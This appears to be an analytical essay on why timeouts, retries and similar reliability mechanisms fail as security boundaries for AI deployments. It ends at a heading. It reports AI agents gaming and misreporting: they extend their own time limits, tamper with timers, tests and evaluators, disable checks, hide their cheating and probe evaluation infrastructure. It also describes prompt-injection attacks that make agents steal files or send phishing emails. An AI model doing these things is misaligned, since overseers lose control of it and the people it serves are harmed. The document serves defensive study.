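# Reliability mechanisms mistaken for security boundaries in AI deployment safeguards

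## Accidents, adversaries and what makes a safeguard a security boundary

A reliability mechanism keeps a computer system working when parts of it fail by accident. Timeouts stop programs that hang, retries replace lost messages, rate limits prevent overload, process isolation keeps a crash from spreading, and approval prompts catch slips. A security boundary separates parts of a system with different levels of trust and is meant to withstand deliberate attempts to cross it. The two can look alike, and sometimes one piece of software serves as both. Organisations that deploy AI models often rely on reliability mechanisms to contain a misbehaving model or a hostile user, though most of these mechanisms were not designed for that.

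The confusion is older than AI, and checksums in computer networks are a simple example. A checksum is a short number that the sender computes from a message and attaches to the end. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. If noise on the line has changed the message, the numbers will almost always differ. A 32-bit checksum has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a message that noise has thoroughly scrambled passes the check about once in 4.3 billion cases.

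Now suppose someone changes the message on purpose. The rule for computing the checksum is public, so this person can compute a new one for the altered message and attach it. The receiver's comparison then always succeeds, which raises the chance of an undetected change from one in 4.3 billion to certainty, although the checksum software has no bug and nobody has touched it. A message authentication code solves the problem by mixing in a secret key that only the sender and the receiver hold. Anyone else has to guess the code, and with a good 32-bit code each guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right (codes in practical use are usually longer). The odds are the same as for the plain checksum, but they now apply to deliberate changes too. WEP, the early encryption standard for Wi-Fi, relied on a plain 32-bit checksum to detect tampering, and Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed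 in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001) that attackers could alter its messages without detection.

### Fault models and adversaries

The checksum worked as promised against the failures its designers had in mind. Engineers call the list of failures a mechanism should survive its fault model. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, assumes that each bit of a message may flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, at random and independently of the others. Under that assumption, a well-chosen code catches every error of up to a known number of flipped bits. Accidents alone can break the assumption. A link may drop or repeat a bit mid-stream, and equipment between sender and receiver may process the data in a way that gives the errors a pattern. The study excludes dropped and repeated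 bits from its scope and lists patterned errors among the things a designer still has to check.

An adversary is anything that selects its actions to get past a safeguard. Extending a list of random failures does not protect against one, because an adversary can study the list and do something that is not on it. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, found that manufacturers of early shared computers had assumed a benign setting in which any apparent violation was a mistake. As a result, he wrote, "the controls that do exist are there to contain accidents or errors."

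*Programming Satan's Computer*, by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham, is about cryptographic protocols, exchanges of about two to five messages by which computers prove their identity or agree on a key. It compares writing these very small programs for a hostile setting to programming a computer under Satan's control, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Most engineers instead program Murphy's computer, where things go wrong through bad luck.

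Experts overlooked serious flaws in these protocols for years. Denning and Sacco proposed one protocol in 1982, and Abadi noticed that it was broken only in 1994. The flaw in another, which Needham and Schroeder designed in 1978, went unnoticed for seventeen years. In both protocols, a message left out the name of one of the parties, so a dishonest participant could reuse it with somebody else. Honest participants and line noise don't reuse messages this way, so no amount of normal operation would have revealed the flaw.

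### Average risk and worst-case risk

An adversary also changes how to calculate risk. Suppose a safeguard is meant to stop harmful actions, which can reach it by three paths (the figures here are invented).

| Path | Accidents arriving this way, per 1,000 | Share the safeguard misses | Accidents missed | Missed if an adversary sends all 1,000 this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 2% | 18 | 20 |
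| B | 99 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 600 |

If harmful actions arise only by accident, the safeguard misses about 19.6 in every 1,000, or 2%. This is the weighted average Σwᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of harmful actions that take path i and pᵢ is the chance that the safeguard misses an action on that path. An adversary chooses the path, so the weights no longer apply and the risk moves towards the largest pᵢ the adversary can reach. Here that is 60%, about thirty times the average.

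The most effective repair also differs between accidents and adversaries. Making the safeguard ten times as reliable on path A cuts missed accidents from 19.6 to 3.4 per 1,000, but an adversary who uses path C still succeeds 60% of the time. Closing path C prevents only 0.6 missed accidents per 1,000, which hardly anyone would notice in the operating figures, but it reduces the adversary's success rate to 2%.

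Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved a more general version of this problem, in which a defender divides a limited budget among several sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the greatest effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Both differ from the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

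A real adversary may not reach the limit set by the largest weakness, because somebody has to find path C first. But many attackers can use one discovery. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank whose cash cards carried the customer's PIN in encrypted form, with nothing to tie it to the account number. Customers would rarely if ever have run into this weakness by accident, but a criminal noticed it and taught others to exploit it, and it became a regular source of loss. The fraud led to at least two trials, and the bad publicity forced the bank to change how its cash machines checked customers.

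Some risk analysts do not accept that opponents need a separate method. Ezell and colleagues, following practice at the US Department of Homeland Security, multiplied the probability of an attack by its probability of success and by its consequences. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether they concern terrorism, natural disasters or machine failures. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with a counterexample. Attack A has a 30% chance of success, attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

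Under the standard analysis, the defender expects the attacker to choose B and spends the whole budget protecting against it, which saves an expected 540,000 lives. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but light protection against both now saves 576,000. Defending against B alone is correct if the attacker can learn very little beforehand. The defender's estimate of 60% was accurate in both situations, so a better estimate would not have helped. The defender needed to work out what the attacker could learn before acting.

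Waiting has a similar effect, since an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can choose a moment when defences are weak. Brown and Cox point out that an attacker who waits until success looks nearly certain will succeed more often than one who strikes early, so a single "probability of success" means little unless the analyst says how patient the attacker is.

### Crashes and arbitrary faults

Some fault models in reliability engineering are broad enough to include an adversary, but they take more resources to meet. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease considered a group of computers that must agree on a decision while some of them are faulty. They put no limit on what a faulty computer might do, so it could send conflicting information to different members of the group.

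"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes an army whose generals communicate by messenger. With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can prevent agreement. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which because the messages are the same in both cases. Adding a fourth general solves this, because each lieutenant can then compare three reports and follow the majority. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

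Surviving crashes takes fewer machines, because a crashed machine sends no messages and so can't send false ones. When messages may arrive late, a system usually needs 2f + 1 machines to survive f crashes, so that a majority is still running. Surviving three failures therefore takes seven machines if they can only crash and ten if they can fail in any way. A seven-machine system with software written for crashes keeps working if three machines lose power, but an intruder who controls one machine may be able to corrupt the result.

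If orders carry signatures that nobody can forge, loyal generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors, provided they can tell when a message is missing, as Lamport and colleagues assumed. Lieutenant 2 can no longer misreport what the commander wrote. Signatures help for the same reason that a keyed code improves on a plain checksum, which is that they take an option away from the adversary.

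### What Microsoft counts as a boundary

Microsoft is one of the few software companies that state publicly which of their mechanisms they expect to hold against an attacker. Its document on when it will issue security updates for Windows defines a security boundary as "a logical separation between the code and data of security domains" that differ in how far the system trusts them. The classic example is the separation between the kernel (the core of the operating system) and ordinary programs. The document lists ten boundaries, including those between processes, between users and between virtual machines. Microsoft intends to issue a security update for any flaw that defeats one of these boundaries and is severe enough. Anything the document does not name is by default not a boundary.

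A shorter table lists components "commonly mistaken as boundaries". It includes Windows Server Containers, which share one kernel and which Microsoft advises against using to separate customers who may be hostile to one another. It also includes the separation between an administrator and the kernel, because an administrator can already switch off security features and remove updates. The third entry is the Hyper-V Administrators group, which lets staff manage virtual machines without full administrator rights. Microsoft says in its severity guidance that bugs only administrators can trigger are by definition not security concerns "but are still reliability issues". A memory error may therefore be a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, depending on who can trigger it.

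User Account Control (UAC), introduced with Windows Vista, resembles a security boundary but is not one. It displays a prompt when a program tries to make a system-wide change. A standard user has to supply an administrator's password, while an administrator only has to agree. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* states that a way round this consent prompt does not count as a vulnerability. The company classes UAC as defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that protection does not depend on any one of them. In Microsoft's usage, such a feature makes attacks harder but may have limitations by design that keep it from stopping them completely.

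Google Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, has explained those limitations. Under UAC, an administrator's everyday programs run under the same account as programs with full powers and share their files and settings, so a hostile everyday program can interfere with what the more powerful programs rely on. Then, in Windows 7, Microsoft reduced the number of prompts by letting some of its own programs gain full powers without asking, which presumably helped malware authors too. A public catalogue now lists 81 techniques for getting past UAC, some of which Microsoft has since blocked. The prompt still helps guard against accidents, for instance when an administrator starts an installer by mistake.

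Microsoft has since built a replacement, Administrator Protection, which runs privileged programs under a separate hidden account and asks for authorisation every time. Microsoft calls it a new security boundary and says it will fix reported flaws in it. Project Zero found nine ways round it in preview versions, and Microsoft fixed them all. One relied on behaviour that the researcher had noticed years earlier as a possible weakness in UAC but never reported, because UAC was not a boundary and a report would have served no purpose. Whether a company calls something a boundary therefore affects how strong it becomes, because the label determines which flaws people look for, report and repair. Microsoft had switched Administrator Protection off by December 2025 because of a compatibility problem with applications, and in April 2026 it was still promising to release it later.

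### The reference monitor

Microsoft's list records one company's commitments. The 1972 Air Force report offers a more general test. It dealt with computers that people with different security clearances would share, where the main threat was a malicious user who had a valid account and could write programs. Guards and locked rooms can't stop such a user, so the machine itself has to control what programs may do. Anderson called this defence a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to read, change or run something against a list of what the program's user may do.

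The checking mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can make it approve anything. It must always be invoked, and any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements.

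Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reasonable way to stop a faulty program from damaging others. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always apply. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and several teams had already shown that it could be tampered with by breaking into it.

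UAC fails the same test in two ways. Privileged and unprivileged programs run under the same account, so an unprivileged program can interfere with a privileged one. Windows can also elevate Microsoft's own programs without showing the prompt.

The US Defense Department later built its criteria for evaluating secure computers around these requirements, but softened the one about size. According to *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, a part of those criteria, the trusted portion of a system has to be organised simply enough to be analysed thoroughly. Systems whose makers had added security afterwards went into the lower classes, because the trusted portion then covered most of the system and the only evidence for trusting it came from tests, which can't be exhaustive for something so complex. Anderson had earlier made a similar complaint about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into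 computers for the military, arguing that if a team failed, the system's security was still unknown.

A reference monitor depends on correct identification of the user, physical protection of the equipment, and hardware that either works properly or tolerates its own faults. A security boundary therefore depends on reliability. The monitor also checks only whether an action is permitted, not whether it is wise.

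### Who the adversary is in an AI deployment

The most familiar adversary is a hostile user, who may have a paid account and be entitled to send requests. An agent, an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account, also reads web pages, messages and files written by strangers. Any of these may contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions planted to divert the agent from its user's task. Whoever plants them needs no account and may never deal with the operator. A reference monitor only partly protects against this, because a diverted agent can do harm with permissions it properly holds. Giving the agent fewer permissions limits the damage.

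The model can be an adversary too, if it pursues a goal that its operators did not intend. It doesn't need to be malicious or even represent the safeguard as an enemy, because once a safeguard stands between a model and its goal, selecting actions that reach the goal means selecting actions that get past the safeguard. A harness is the ordinary software that carries out an agent's tool calls, tracks its time and records what it does. Suppose that the harness blocks 99 of the 100 ways to reach a file that the agent's task seems to require. A faulty program that took one of the ways at random would get through 1% of the time. An agent that tries something else after each refusal will probably find the unblocked way, given enough time, and its attempts will look in the log like persistence with a difficult task.

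Many failures of AI models are accidents. Models mistype file names, misread instructions and repeat themselves. For such errors, the average failure rate is the right measure, and reliability mechanisms work as intended. But an operator cannot tell from a single event, such as an attempt to open a file outside the permitted folder, whether the model made a mistake or was looking for a way around a restriction. The mix of the two can also change when an operator puts a new model in the same harness. A weak model may stop when it hits a refusal, while a more capable successor may work through the alternatives. Years without incident with weaker models are then poor evidence about the new one.

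Four questions help determine whether a safeguard can serve as a security boundary. They draw on Anderson's requirements and on how the odds of failure change when an opponent chooses the inputs.

- Is enforcement out of the adversary's reach? A check offers little protection if the adversary can edit it, stop it or supply the information on which it depends.
- Does every path pass through it? An unguarded path that accidents almost never take may be the only one that an adversary uses.
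- Does it survive chosen inputs and repetition? A low failure rate on ordinary traffic leaves open what happens when someone picks the worst input, or tries ten thousand times.
- What happens when it fails? A safeguard that cannot run its check may fail open, which lets the action proceed, or fail closed, which stops it. Failing open keeps a service available through an accidental outage, but it also gives an adversary a reason to cause one.

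## Time limits and guards that run beside the model's own code

A timeout stops work that takes too long. A supervising program starts a clock when it starts a task. It collects the result if the task finishes in time; otherwise it stops the task and usually records a failure. Programmers need timeouts because a program stuck in an endless loop can look exactly like a slow one, and no general method can always tell them apart. A timeout will sometimes kill slow work that would have succeeded, but it limits the time a hung program can waste to a known amount.

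A timeout is meant to stop a program that runs too long by accident. Whoever sets one assumes that the program won't interfere with the clock, the supervisor or the limit itself. That assumption holds for a program stuck in an endless loop, but it may not hold for code written by an AI model, particularly if the code can reach the clock or the limit.

### HumanEval's reliability guard

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of 164 programming problems for measuring how well a model writes code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had a model write 200 programs for each problem and ran all 32,800 against a few tests. Many of the programs were wrong. Codex, the model they introduced, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. If 1% of the programs never finished, the first of those 328 would stall the measurement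 forever without a timeout, while a three-second limit would keep their total running time to about 16 minutes.

OpenAI's test program has two timers. One runs in the same process as the generated program (a process is a running program with its own memory) and interrupts that program when its time is up. The other runs in a parent process, which waits one second longer and then kills the child process if it is still running. Before it runs any generated code, the test program also calls a function named `reliability_guard`, which disables many of the commands that delete files or start and stop other programs, and can cap memory use. The function is meant to keep a faulty program from disturbing the test, for instance by deleting files or launching copies of itself until the machine freezes.

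A list of disabled commands works well against accidents, because a program that deletes files by mistake will most likely use a standard command to do it. The list is a weaker defence against an adversary, and the guard runs in the same process as the code it restrains, which makes it a poor security boundary. OpenAI's programmers wrote in a comment that the function "is NOT a security sandbox" and that nobody should blindly run untrusted code, including code from models, outside a real sandbox. The instructions for OpenAI's *HumanEval* repeat the advice. OpenAI also released the program with the line that runs generated code switched off, so users had to edit the file, right below a warning, before they could run any generated code.

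OpenAI built a sandbox for its own experiments. It used gVisor, which gives programs an emulated version of the host computer's resources, and firewall rules that blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment. Chen and colleagues wanted to stop programs from modifying the host, reading sensitive data, sending data out, or leaving behind anything that would survive the test. The guard that runs beside the model's code helps only to stop programs from modifying the host, and mainly when they would do so by accident.

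Other projects copied the guard. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, offers a version in *code_eval / execute.py*, with a note that it was adapted from OpenAI's release. The leaderboard for EffiBench, a test of how efficiently generated code runs, has a copy in *effibench-leaderboard / execution.py* with OpenAI's warning intact. Another version, extended to ten programming languages, keeps the comment that users should take precautions before activating the risky line, but the line is already active.

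None of this proves that anyone ran the copies unprotected. A sandbox normally surrounds the whole test program, so it would not show up in these files, and whoever activated the line may have set one up first. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites several research groups that ran generated code in containers or other isolated environments. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests for it, sends the code and the tests to a separate sandbox service. But *SandboxEval* also reports, anecdotally, that individual researchers run generated code on personal laptops with few or no protections. Anyone who does that with a copy of the guard is relying on it for protection that its authors said it could not provide.

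### The AI Scientist's time limit

In HumanEval, a model writes a program once and the test program runs it. But an agent can see that its program timed out and then change the program. The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, is such an agent. It proposes a machine learning idea, edits a file of experiment code to test it, runs the code and writes up the results as a paper.

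*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded their time limit, the AI system running them tried to extend the limit rather than speed them up. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, shows one such edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four. In another run the system added a command that made the experiment relaunch itself, and the processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In a third, it saved its progress at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage.

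A widely discussed blog post, *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, described these incidents as an AI acquiring more time, more storage and more copies of itself, the kind of resource-seeking some safety researchers had predicted. In the comments, a reader called nostalgebraist disagreed after comparing the published screenshots with Sakana's released code. The system's job was to edit one file, the experiment, which a separate harness launched. In the released version, the time limit is in the harness, which the system apparently can't change. The edit in the screenshot looked like a change to the experiment file, which may have had its own time limit in an earlier version. None of the released instructions mentioned the limit.

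On this reading, the system changed a number in a file that its developers had asked it to edit. nostalgebraist attributed the relaunching to a confusing instruction about how the experiment would be run, and the terabyte to waste. The system's own explanation for the longer limit, that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds, fits this account. It proposed increasing the limit or adding a way to handle timeouts. Another commenter had seen junior engineers do the same to get a failing test to pass. This reading remains uncertain because the screenshots matched nothing in the released logs and the original instructions may have been different.

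Accounts of the sandboxing differ too. Dharna and colleagues, who include some of the system's developers, describe a "controlled sandbox". The 2024 paper on *The AI Scientist* says the implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommends containers, restricted internet access and storage limits for anyone who runs it. The earlier description is probably more reliable, since it accompanied the code and served as a warning to people about to use it.

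If nostalgebraist is right, the episode is weak evidence that the model wanted more resources or understood that it was breaking a rule, but it is still good evidence about where to put a time limit. The developers thought of two hours as a constraint, but a limit inside the experiment file is only a default setting. An agent may change it while debugging the file, so the limit can fail without anyone attacking it. If the limit is in the harness, as it is in the released code, the harness will stop the run after two hours even if the agent changes the limit in the experiment file to four.

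### Tampering with timers and tests

Another possible remedy is to tell the model not to tamper with the limit. That would remove the ambiguity that nostalgebraist pointed out, but it may not change what the model does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried this with OpenAI's o3 (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how the score is calculated. METR took a task on which o3 often did this, added various instructions, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

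METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model's program returned an answer the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timing, so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no each time. A misunderstanding, which may explain the AI Scientist's edit, is therefore unlikely here, though METR acknowledges that models may see such tasks as games where unconventional solutions are welcome.

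o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's collections of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of roughly 30%, and on one task it did so in every run. METR's suggested reason is that on RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get round and perhaps put the idea in its way. The tasks were also harder and the harness was different, so the comparison doesn't settle the cause. METR also had people attempt its tasks, with money for high scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. On rare occasions, though, people did fail to start their clocks on time.

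A search process can tamper with its tests without understanding them. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write many variations of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that the system had found where the evaluator kept the correct answer in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. By Novikov's account, the models behind FunSearch's mathematical results were very simple. The process kept whatever scored well, including a program that altered the answer, so a safeguard has to treat FunSearch as an adversary.

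The rates are lower in ordinary benchmarks. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports a search of old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, 0.2% of the logs showed an agent succeeding because it had disabled some of the checks. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, agents succeeded in 4.8% of logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the flaw the task specified. Both figures are given as lower bounds. An evaluator can review a few suspect runs and discard them, but an operator who uses the same kind of check to approve changes to a live system has a harder problem, because at a rate of 0.2%, 20 of every 10,000 changes would be wrongly approved.

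The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it examined had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI examined five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer, and attacking the system the model was running on. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training. Models often did not admit cheating when asked, so an operator can't rely on an agent to report that it has changed a timer or a test.

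In one case, AISI accidentally misconfigured a test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had not been built securely. A timeout would normally end an unsolvable task after a while, but the model used the time it had to look for a way into the system testing it.

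Similar behaviour occurs in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes coding agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, compares three ways of catching it: checking whether the agent has edited the test files, running tests the agent has not seen, and asking another model to judge the solution. The model judge worked very well in clear cases, while the unseen tests added little. METR warns against training a model by punishing the cheating that a monitor catches, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then closing them.

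### Limits enforced from outside

A time limit holds against an agent that cannot change the limit, the clock or the program that ends the run. Rabin and colleagues describe limits of this kind in Dyff, a platform for testing AI systems. Each piece of untrusted code runs in its own container, and Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, limits its time and resources. Code inside a container can set its own timers, but they don't affect those limits. This protection depends on how well the container isolates the code from Kubernetes.

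An agent can still have some control over its own time limit. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system of agents that runs studies with human participants. Its coding agent sets its own timeout, up to a fixed ceiling. The agent may need to allow more time for a slow statistical model, and its timeout will catch most hung programs early. Only the ceiling has to hold against an agent that tries to run for longer than it should.

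Time, processor use and memory each need their own limit. A program waiting for a reply uses hardly any processor time, while a program running on 64 processors can use 32 hours of it in half an hour. The limits also have to cover every process that a run starts, since an experiment that relaunches itself, as the AI Scientist's did, soon creates many. The time allowed for single attempts can also add up. *CodeScientist* (2025), another system for automated research, allowed 90 minutes for each round of debugging and six hours for a whole experiment. Its developers ran 250 experiments, so they could have used at most 1,500 hours. Without the six-hour limit, that maximum would have depended on how many rounds each experiment took.

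These limits let an operator calculate in advance the most computing a run can use, but they don't restrict what the code does in that time. Rabin and colleagues wrote 51 tests of what untrusted code can do on a machine, including eight that try to contact the outside world by web request, email, file transfer and other means. Dyff blocked all eight. On a research laptop with no sandbox they succeeded, as did attempts to restart or shut down the machine. None of these actions takes long. In three seconds a program can send about 37 megabytes over a 100-megabit connection, and a file of passwords is usually much smaller. Blocking the network helps prevent such transfers, while shortening the timeout to one second would hardly help.

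Stopping a program also doesn't undo what it has done. If a timeout had ended the AI Scientist's run after two hours, the files it had already saved would still have been on the disk. Messages stay sent, and a job that the program started on another machine may keep running. If a later run can read the saved files, an agent can save its progress and resume, so a limit of two hours per run doesn't limit the whole project to two hours. Sandboxes do not always keep runs apart. Rabin and colleagues cite a study which found that files uploaded in one session of the sandbox OpenAI connected to its GPT model were readable in another. An operator can prevent this by giving every run a fresh environment and deleting it afterwards, along with any storage the run could write to.

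## Retries and repeated attempts

A timeout ends a stalled attempt, and a retry starts a new one. Retries help because many faults are brief, such as a dropped network message or a server that is too busy to answer. If a request fails 10% of the time and failures are independent, two tries both fail 1% of the time and three tries all fail 0.1% of the time. Because most requests succeed on the first try, a program that allows up to three tries sends only 1.11 requests on average.

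This only works if the failures are independent. Suppose one percentage point of the 10% comes from outages that last through all three tries. The chance that all three fail is then about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the simple estimate, and a fourth or fifth try hardly reduces it. Programmers therefore often make a program wait longer before each new try, which gives an outage time to end, and stop after a few tries.

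Retries are meant for failures that go away by themselves, but a simple retry loop treats refusals and impossible tasks the same way.

### The same formula for an attacker

An attacker can use retries too. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 500.

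A safeguard can withstand repeated attacks if the chance of success per try is small enough for the number of tries an attacker can make. Against a good 32-bit message authentication code, an attacker needs about 3 billion guesses for an even chance of success, which takes five weeks at 1,000 guesses a second, and each additional bit doubles that time. For prompt injection, published success rates per try range from a fraction of a percent to more than half. Language model output is also partly random, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated unchanged.

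CAISI published an early measurement of repeated attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). It tested an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and planted instructions for five tasks in the material the agent read. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The others were to run a malicious program, forward a login code, send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and steal and delete the user's largest files before demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try at each attack to 80% with 25 tries.

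The formula predicts a much higher success rate. At 57% per try, an attacker should have a 92% chance of success after three tries and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing 25 times in a row. The prediction is wrong because 57% is an average over tasks with widely different success rates. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack worked 71% of the time on each of four tasks and never on a fifth. The average success rate would be 57% for a single try and about 80% after 25 tries, because the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at the first four tasks and still have failed at the fifth. CAISI's actual rates did not follow this exact pattern, but the formula overestimates success after repeated tries for any mixture of easy and hard tasks.

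When some tasks are easy and others are hard, repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Twenty failures in a row suggest that the attacker's task is hard, so the twenty-first attempt is less likely to succeed than the first seemed to be. Similarly, an outage can cause all of an engineer's retries to fail. Such correlated failures reduce reliability, but they protect a system against an attacker who keeps repeating the same attempt.

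Tests of later models show the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan measured how often strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 after one, ten and 100 attempts. Anthropic published similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. VentureBeat reported results from that card for an agent that operates a graphical interface. The last column of the table applies the formula to the success rate for a single attempt.

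| Test | Success in one try | Number of tries | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula's estimate is nearly right at ten tries but far too high at 100, presumably because the early tries succeed on the easy cases and leave the harder ones. The single-try success rate of 4.7% is still far below the 63% an attacker can reach with 100 tries, so an operator who expects repeated attacks needs success rates measured at the number of tries an attacker could plausibly make.

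Extra safeguards lowered an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without extra safeguards. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker if each one has truly zero chance of success. An operator can sometimes ensure this by removing the agent's ability to do the harmful thing, such as the network connection it would need to send a stolen file.

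The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. It assumes that p stays the same, while a real attacker learns from each failure and changes the attack. In another part of its test, CAISI raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81% by developing attacks specifically for the model.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A much larger set of data on repeated attacks comes from a contest held by Gray Swan with AI companies and the British and US governments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and let the participant control one piece of text that the agent would read. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a specified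 harmful action and did not reveal this in its final reply to the user.

The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. If attempts against each model were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 139 tries against Opus 4.5 and about 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 139 emails is not many for an attacker who can send them automatically.

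The contest's results show how rough these estimates are. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, they should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, or 30 of the 37, but they broke 13. Part of the gap may come from uneven effort, since participants could choose their targets. The rest suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others, as in CAISI's test.

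The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained pressure. Some later successes repeated earlier discoveries, though. For two models, sharp rises coincided with the discovery of templates that worked widely. One participant's template, with small changes of wording, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, in a sample of about 2,700.

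Attackers can reuse an attack that has worked once, so later successes take fewer tries. At a success rate of 0.5% per try, finding a working attack on Opus 4.5 takes 200 attempts on average. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, the attacks worked at least half of the time on the Claude and GPT models, so a second success takes about two tries. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Somebody who develops an attack on one model may therefore need only a few tries on another, and an operator who limits tries on the second model cannot count those made on the first.

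These rates are not forecasts for real deployments. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas most real attackers would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks in which the attacker can't respond to the agent within a conversation. The rates also depend on what counts as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but many of those attempts failed other criteria, such as the requirement that the reply conceal the action. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and their developers have since released stronger models.

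### What zero successes can show

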